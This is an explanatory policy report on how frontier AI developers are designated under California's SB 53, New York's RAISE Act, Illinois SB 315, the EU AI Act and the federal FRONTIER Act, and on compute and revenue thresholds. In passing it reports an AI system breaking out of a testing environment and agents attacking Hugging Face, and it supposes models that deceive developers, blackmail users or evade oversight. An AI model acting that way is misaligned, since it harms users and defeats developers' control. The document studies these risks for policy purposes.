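# Designating frontier AI developers and setting their legal duties

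## What it means to designate a frontier developer

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. A growing number of laws give these companies duties that most other AI firms do not have. California enacted the first such American statute in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a comparable category for models. All of these laws depend on designation, meaning any legal step, whether automatic or by official decision, that puts a company or model in a category with extra duties.

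### One company under California's law

Suppose a company in San Francisco that builds foundation models is about to train a new language model. Foundation models learn from broad data and can adapt to many different tasks, so the same model may draft contracts and debug software. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which is why laws on frontier AI treat their theft as a serious event.

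Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 8,000 years to reach that total, and 100,000 such chips would take about a month. Specialists sometimes confuse this total with a measure of speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, mistakenly describes the thresholds as operations per second.

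Our company crosses the first threshold, becoming a frontier developer, when it starts the training run, perhaps months before a customer sees the model. SB 53 covers any entity that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the compute from later fine-tuning counts toward the model's total. The threshold is self-executing, which means the company applies the test to itself and the duties bind it without any official decision or notice.

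Once a company becomes a frontier developer, it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model. It also may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. If its annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer and must also publish a safety framework, a written protocol for how it assesses and reduces severe risks. A start-up that trained an identical model with investors' money but had little revenue would have to make the reports but not publish a framework.

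SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, by both the scale of the harm and how it comes about. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both conditions, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists them side by side, as if either were enough. A model that helps a swindler take $20 million from pensioners does real harm, which other laws may punish, but that harm falls outside this definition.

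### Why single out a few firms

Most rules about AI apply when it is used, such as when a bank scores a loan application or a hospital reads a scan. For the most capable models that may be too late, because severe harm could arise while the developer is still training the model, testing it, or using it internally. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made this point in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), saying that one of the country's most advanced systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. She named no company, but OpenAI had concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to its incident report the following month. A law covering only businesses that use AI would not have applied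 to that event. SB 53 does apply during this earlier period, because it requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use.

The small number of firms that can build such models also matters, because a regulator can know each of them individually. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* gives Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of firms a Senate bill would affect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, has evaluation agreements with those three plus Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. Twenty companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. There is no agreed count, but plausible answers run from about five to about twenty.

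The third consideration is cost, because writing a risk protocol or hosting an auditor takes staff time that a company with billions in revenue can spare much more easily than a company of thirty people. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the federal FRONTIER Act on this ground, saying it would bind "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leave start-ups alone.

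All this assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the dangerous models are the expensive ones. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, disputed this in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous, and that a law about large ones could give the public a false sense of security. The EU partly addresses the problem by letting its regulator also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. California's process is slower, because its Department of Technology may recommend new definitions but the legislature has to adopt them. Until it does, a cheap but dangerous model stays outside the law.

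### From licensing proposals to SB 53

The idea of separate rules for frontier AI dates from 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI was asking governments to license powerful models, and EU legislators were reworking their draft AI Act to cover generative systems. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting to show governments what was under development, and a way to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option.

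President Joe Biden took up the reporting part in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government on the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. It did not create a licence. Because it was only an executive order, President Donald Trump was able to rescind it soon after returning to office in January 2025. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later US bills back to Biden's order.

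In California, State Senator Scott Wiener wrote a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire independent auditors every year, and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill also placed obligations on companies that rent out computing power. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that its provisions on developers' liability were among the most controversial. Industry opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

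He then commissioned a group of experts to advise on what should replace it. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, and in July Wiener rewrote a pending bill, SB 53, along those lines. The rewritten bill omitted the shutdown duty and the pre-training requirements. A duty to retain outside evaluators was added that month but removed before the final text. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and according to Center Forward (2026), it took effect on 1 January 2026.

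CSIS saw a pattern in this history, with the most demanding proposals failing and modest ones that mirror what companies already do becoming law. That fairly describes 2024 and 2025, but the pattern rests mostly on one governor's veto, and the next state to legislate did not quite fit it.

### Where the law stands

New York became the second state to legislate in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after an audit requirement that had met fierce opposition was removed. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires independent audits, a provision that California had dropped. According to Dunne (2026), no other US jurisdiction requires such audits. Dunne regards the three statutes as an apparently coordinated set, in which California provides transparency, New York provides incident reporting and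 an oversight office, and Illinois provides the audit.

Other states have proposed similar laws but not enacted them. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are at earlier stages. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law with the same compute threshold as California's, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

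Outside the United States, the EU AI Act applies its heavier duties to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI statute, includes safety duties for models above a compute threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a proposal called the Frontier Model Transparency Framework and offered it to state, federal and international legislators.

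Congress has passed nothing comparable. Its most developed text began on 4 June 2026 as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed whole, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans (Franklin and Houchin) and two more Democrats (Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

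The bill has stayed there. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*), but the partnership behind it was under strain. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarised the dispute, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

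The Senate has no agreed bill. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September discussing a duty on developers to guard against catastrophic risks, along with a federal power to block unsafe releases. On 14 September Trump said that existing authorities were adequate. Reuters, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, took this as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

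The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Instrument | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | In force since August 2024; duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework | July 2025 | Company proposal without legal force |
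| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In House committees; revision outlined, full text unpublished |
| Senate negotiations | Stalled by 29 September 2026 | No agreed bill |

The midterm elections of 3 November affect the federal part of this table because they gave Democrats control of Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From January 2027, they will run the committees and decide which bills get hearings. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI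 Rules*. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a House seat.

The new majorities cannot legislate alone, however. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Any federal designation law before 2029 therefore needs Republican votes and probably the president's consent. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Cruz said after the election that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

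States may well act first. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans in November and now hold 30. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

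## Choosing what the law attaches to: models, companies or uses

Legislators drafting a designation law, in Congress or in a state, must decide early whether it attaches to models with certain properties, companies of a certain size, or particular uses of AI. The duties fall on a person or company in every case, but the choice determines which companies come under the law and how much of their work it covers. Drafters have to choose both the trigger, which is the fact that brings a company under the law, and the substance, which is what the company must then do. The trigger can be a model even if the duties cover the whole company.

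*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law attach to companies, with a developer's size as the main trigger. Dean Ball is a policy researcher who later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Much of their argument is criticism of the other two options, models and uses, which have strengths of their own.

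### Uses

Supporters of regulating uses argue that harm occurs where a model is used. A language model has no effect on a loan applicant until a bank uses it to score applications, and the bank knows more than the developer about its customers and its other checks. Supporters also say that rules on use let developers experiment without having to obtain licences or meet technical standards. Much existing law already regulates uses; identity fraud, for example, is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. According to Saxena, the June discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan also separates development from use. It would displace state laws on how developers build models but leave in place state laws on how people use them.

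Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that, for the most severe risks, the point of use is the wrong place to intervene. If a model acquires a tendency to deceive people, it probably does so in training, and the customers who use it later have little ability to detect or correct it. Those customers may also be the victims, for example if the model blackmails them, and it would not be sensible to make them responsible for preventing that. To regulate uses, lawmakers would also have to foresee what people will do with a system that can do almost anything. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that policymakers developed many of their tools for predictive AI, such as systems that score or classify people, and that the generality of newer models calls for a different response.

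They also dispute that rules on use are lighter, citing HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Bills in at least a dozen states shared its basic framework. HB 1709 would have required each developer, distributor and business user of AI to write a risk management plan and an algorithmic impact assessment for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and healthcare. These decisions included the small choices leading to a final one. An employer advertising a vacancy on social media might therefore have had to write both documents before posting it, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Using a language model to draft the job description might have triggered the same requirement.

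Ball and Ramakrishnan tell this story about a small business, although by their own description the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The story still applies to larger employers. But HB 1709 was a civil rights bill with an extremely wide definition, and a legislature could write a much narrower law, such as a ban on one dangerous use. The example shows how expensive a loosely drafted law on uses can become, but that isn't enough to reject all laws on uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about training is harder to answer, because a narrower definition wouldn't help a customer notice a deceptive model.

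They do accept that some rules on use may be warranted. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, likewise treats special rules for frontier AI as a complement to rules on particular uses.

### Models

The EU AI Act attaches its heavier duties to individual models. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate that model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces the reporting duty to Article 55. A company with one such model and twenty without systemic risk owes these duties only for that one model. European product safety law similarly makes a manufacturer responsible for each type of machine or toy it sells.

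Attaching duties to models means that they follow the source of the danger, whoever owns it. A university spin-off with hardly any revenue would have the same duties as Google if it trained a covered model, while a conglomerate with huge revenue but only modest models would have none. The category can also move with the technology. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models.

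A trigger based on training compute also has practical advantages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden on the industry would be low because only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. In 2023 Toner and Fist, researchers at two Washington think tanks, held workshops on how to define frontier AI. They concluded that compute is fairly easy to measure and, for a given type of model, strongly correlated with capability, but that it would not be enough on its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the problem with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used too little compute to reach the usual American threshold.

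The idea of one or two training runs a year also fits poorly with how developers now work. Ball (2025) observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies were already making small changes to their models' weights almost every week. They also fine-tune old models, combine them, and add scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps. If a duty applies to every new model, the law has to define what counts as new. Requiring a full risk report for each small change would be unworkable, but a looser test of what counts as new could easily miss an important change.

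American drafters have struggled to define what counts as a substantial modification to a model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official set the criteria within 180 days of enactment. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, that makes a risk assessment necessary. This definition is nearly circular, because developers would use it to find out whether they have anything to assess and report.

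Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any of its models, and on the tests it ran. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as major or substantial, but a mistake would do less harm because a change the company wrongly considered minor should appear in its next regular report.

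Instead of relying on a crude proxy such as compute, the law might apply directly to models with a dangerous property, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon or a tendency to deceive their developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward ignorance, because a company that found the property would take on new duties it could have avoided by not testing. If developers tested less, the loss could be serious, since the public depends on their tests for much of what it knows about these models. Such properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

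Capability triggers still appear in proposed legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (June 2026 bill text) would have a cabinet secretary set "capability or other thresholds" and then designate both developers and models that could pose significant risks. Officials would make the decision, but companies would still have an incentive not to look for capabilities that could lead to designation, unless officials could run the tests themselves. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a company almost certainly knows roughly how much computing it has paid for. A company-based trigger avoids it too, although a duty to report discoveries still gives the company some reason to discover less. The duty to disclose which tests the company ran is therefore an important part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

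### Companies

Their main argument for designating companies is that some serious risks don't come from any particular model. Suppose a developer finds a much better training method but guards it badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and uses it to build powerful models. Or suppose the developer fails to vet a new employee, who sabotages its internal safety systems. Managers might also quietly abolish the internal procedure meant to prevent such failures. A developer could comply fully with a law that regulates models and still let all of this happen.

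Other risks come from models in combination. Developers increasingly divide difficult tasks among many AI agents, and a few hundred small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below any compute threshold. A company might also own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together even if neither is alone. If a company uses a badly behaved model to train its successors or monitor the company's security, the fault can spread well beyond that model.

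Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, and contrast both with drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one by one, and a pill does not normally become riskier because of what its manufacturer does later. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI service with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bank's product, because the developer keeps changing it and attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards.

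Companies are also a more stable basis for regulation than models. By the paper's count, five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and that list changes much more slowly than the list of best models. A legislator without technical training can understand the paper's sample trigger, which is spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Firms might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways of dealing with that.

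Ball and Ramakrishnan call their paper exploratory, and its hypothetical cases do not show that a law on models has ever failed in one of these ways. Others have reached similar conclusions, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes auditing developers, but not companies that only deploy their systems, because developers control the basic nature of what those systems can do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), which covers capability improvements that come from outside the model, treats company-level governance as a foundation that needs other measures on top. That seems about right. The risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe are a good reason to write duties for the whole company, but a weaker reason to ignore models when deciding which companies owe them.

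### Hybrids

Recent American laws and bills combine model-based and company-based triggers. They cover a company if it trains a certain kind of model, and the duties then extend to how the company conducts itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan briefly mention this hybrid as a possible step towards a trigger based fully on companies. They write that it would secure many of the benefits they want but keep the weaknesses of the model-based trigger.

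SB 53 is a hybrid, because a company comes under it by training a frontier model but owes duties that go beyond that model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to cover internal governance, incident response, and the risk that a model used internally might evade human oversight. The FRONTIER Act has the same kind of trigger and uses tests of both revenue and AI spending for its heavier duties, but it regulates the company itself more closely. A large developer would have to disclose its owners, and an outside auditor would examine its internal controls every year, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority.

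| Law or proposal | What brings a company in | What the main duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | A model above a compute threshold, or one that the regulator designates | That model |
| Texas HB 1709 (2025 bill) | Building, distributing or using AI that makes decisions about consumers | Each such use |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Large annual spending on advanced AI | The company's risky activities as a whole |
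| California SB 53 | A frontier model; revenue decides how heavy the duties are | The company's frontier models, its internal use of them and its governance |
| FRONTIER Act | A frontier model; revenue and AI spending decide how heavy the duties are | The same, plus its ownership and internal controls |

Both texts depend more on the model than the word "hybrid" suggests. Each defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident in which "a frontier model" does something dangerous, so a swarm of smaller models would fall outside the definition even if a designated company ran it. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models that are not frontier models. The cybersecurity provisions require a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but they don't mention training methods, which Ball and Ramakrishnan worry a foreign adversary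 could steal. A legislature persuaded by their examples would have to add coverage of both swarms of smaller models and training methods.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, listed four possible bases for a threshold: the developer's characteristics, the cost of the model, the model's own properties, and its impact, for example the number of commercial users. It advised legislators to start from what the law is meant to achieve. If the worry is that half the economy might depend on one system, the number of users is a better measure than compute. Ball used a user threshold in one provision of his own draft statute, setting it at 25 million monthly users in the United States, including those of affiliates.

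### Entrenching the incumbents

Some critics oppose any scheme that singles out large developers. One complaint is that regulation protects the companies that can afford to comply. Licensing and entry requirements "may privilege incumbents at the expense of competition and innovation", according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*. The Center for Data Innovation objects to thresholds that catch too many firms, and calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of the bill.

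The usual reply is that the burden falls on the incumbents. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". If only the richest companies have to publish frameworks and pay auditors, their smaller rivals gain a slight advantage. The reply is convincing for duties of that kind, as long as the threshold stays high.

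Training frontier models costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a well-funded start-up that wants to compete at the frontier could cross a spending threshold long before it had much income. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample spending trigger could therefore catch such a company earlier than SB 53's revenue test. Publishing a framework would still be a small burden beside a billion-dollar research budget, and it seems unlikely to determine who enters the market.

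*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that governments authorise risky training runs only for developers who submit to oversight, and that they could make access to the latest chips conditional on taking part. Established companies could then lobby for conditions that only they can meet, and a slow or hostile regulator could keep a rival out altogether. The FRONTIER Act would require much less. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a fee, but the provision gives the Commerce Department no grounds for refusing a statement that is in order.

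Toner and Fist warned in 2023 about "regulatory capture by powerful incumbent companies", and a high threshold, if anything, makes that danger worse. With so few designated firms, the regulator will constantly hear from the same people and depend on them for technical knowledge. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had given their views on all the frameworks it compared. Moving the threshold will not answer this part of the objection, so the regulator needs its own expertise.

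### Dangerous models elsewhere

Newsom's objection to the 2024 bill, that smaller models may prove just as dangerous, is more serious because the cost of any given capability falls quickly. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive capability would cost about a tenth as much a year later. At that rate, a capability that first required a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million after two years, and companies that no current scheme would designate could easily afford it.

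Part of the disagreement comes from the word "frontier". Toner and Fist separated two meanings that are often confused: models at the cutting edge and models above some level of risk. The two groups overlap at first but diverge over time, because a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one appears. Toner and Fist thought the first meaning more workable for regulation. In practice, designating the largest developers also targets the cutting edge. This lets the government watch new capabilities appear, but it does little about old capabilities once they have become cheap.

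Supporters reply that the frontier is where nobody yet knows what to expect. Ball describes regulation there as a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do, which gives society some time to prepare. He and Ramakrishnan recommend using that time to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate dangerous systems that have fallen behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess a capable model would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without wide international cooperation.

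SB 53 leaves this gap open, although California's legislators acknowledged in one of its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The FRONTIER Act is more rigid, because it lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If cheap models became dangerous, the Commerce Department could not extend the duties to their developers without a new act of Congress. The objection therefore applies to both, and it will grow stronger as costs fall. It is a reason to add other protections, since dropping the duties on large developers would not make anyone safer from small ones.

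Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raise a further problem because the developer has little control over them after release. A large developer must still meet its duties before it publishes the weights, and the FRONTIER Act treats their release as a substantial modification that requires a new report. But Ball notes that developers often cannot monitor how people use such models, and that people with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. He thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but he called the solution to this problem "unclear". Designation can make a company think harder before it publishes, but the company cannot recall the weights afterwards, and its duties do not bind others who modify the model.

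### Acting too early

The last objection is about timing. In 2023 Toner and Fist reported that many proposed duties were not ready to become law. Developers had no mature practices for managing these risks, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy rules might have encouraged companies to build systems that fell outside them. Mandatory safety tests would have been premature because experts had not agreed on which tests to run. They recommended starting by collecting information, for instance through a register in which developers would report the compute, performance and risk management of their most advanced models.

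Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that uncertainty about the risks is a reason to act. They think the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers learn how large the risks are. On that view, governments should require disclosure before they have proof, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. This is a good argument when the duty is to publish or report. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily by the time California legislated in 2025, so the state was mostly making an existing practice compulsory and more consistent.

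This answer works less well where the law requires somebody to judge whether a company is safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government, would assess whether the very largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks, but there is no settled method for weighing the benefits of a general-purpose model against a small chance of mass death. To allow for some delay, the bill would give a developer up to a year to hire a verification organisation after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to do the work.

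## Setting the thresholds

Most American texts cover companies based on the models they train, and drafters who take this approach must set numerical thresholds. A company whose training compute, revenue or similar measure exceeds a set value owes duties that a company below it does not. Every threshold is partly arbitrary because risk does not jump at the chosen value. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is no more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26. The main concern is therefore how many companies a threshold misclassifies.

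*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests judging a metric by when the developer learns its value, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Timing matters because some duties, such as protecting model weights during training, begin before release. A company that learns only after a year of sales that it was above the threshold cannot go back and meet them.

### Training compute

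Capability tends to rise with training compute, and a developer can calculate that compute in advance because it has to budget for the chips. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two of the six run the text through the model, and the other four calculate how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by both numbers gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same estimate. To reach 10^26 operations with the same model, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

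That sum covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining once took roughly 99% of the compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. By mid-2025, observers estimated that the stages after pretraining used 10 to 20% of the total compute.

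A share of that size can affect whether the law applies. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations. If later stages make up 1% of the total, the total is 9.1 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold, but if they make up 20%, it is 1.125 × 10^26, which is above it. The FRONTIER Act's text on Rep. Trahan's website expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. RAISE and SB 53 also count later modifications, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

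The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, is harder to classify. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model that writes 5 trillion tokens uses 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the American threshold. But developers often discard much of what such models produce. If only one text in ten is good enough to keep, producing 5 trillion usable tokens takes 40% of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention this compute, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to leave it out.

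Failed runs raise a similar problem, because training often breaks down partway and the developer restarts from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should count the repeated work twice, and whether it should count an experimental technique that used a lot of compute and improved nothing. They also ask about models that keep learning after release, since counting all the compute they use would eventually push almost any popular product over the threshold. They think all these questions can be answered, but two states with identically worded laws might answer them differently, and the same model would then be a frontier model in only one of those states.

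In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability, but it is a new model with its own much smaller training run, so the teacher's compute probably doesn't count towards its total. If one company trains both, the teacher has usually brought that company under the law already, but a rival that distils someone else's model could remain outside the law.

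The largest omission from the thresholds is the computing power used for inference, the running of a finished model. Neither the American thresholds nor the EU's count it, although models like o1 give better answers when they have more of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons at length. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, traced the weakness to an assumption that bigger pretraining runs would remain the main source of new capability. The omission matters less when a law places its duties on companies, as long as the developers of efficient small models also train at least one model large enough to cross the threshold.

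A compute threshold that suits one kind of model may also not suit another. Epoch AI found no image generator that it believed was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act have no separate threshold for biology models. They cover only models trained on broad data, so they would probably not cover a specialised biology model of any size.

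Outsiders can check very little of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm a developer's figure, or to learn that a training run took place. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing power a customer rented, but a developer with its own data centres has no outside provider that could do this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier New York AI policy that left companies to decide whether it applied to them. Such a policy risks "null compliance", in which companies file nothing and nobody can tell whether they are exempt or breaking the law.

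Epoch AI often has to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A regulator working from public information could easily make the same mistake.

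Epoch AI's list of models up to mid-2025 gives a rough idea of how many each threshold catches. It has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers that include Huawei and Saudi Aramco. Another 22 models might belong on it. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch marks the estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Several models from OpenAI and Google have no numerical estimate, so the true count may have been higher. On these figures, the American threshold of 10^26 would have caught two developers and missed OpenAI and Google, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 would have caught 12.

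The numbers have almost certainly grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, assuming the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios gave 61 and 528 models for 2030. One company may train many of these, so the growth will affect a law that designates companies less than the EU's, which designates models. But a threshold of 10^26 will stop distinguishing frontier models from others within a few years unless someone has the power to raise it.

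*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that legislators should not set thresholds by compute alone, and that compute works best as a simple first filter. That seems right, since compute is the only informative measure of a model that a developer reliably knows before training starts.

### Revenue and AI spending

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply and, more loosely, how widely people use its products. Accountants already measure it and auditors check it. SB 53 and RAISE both set the threshold for a large frontier developer at more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, including that of affiliates.

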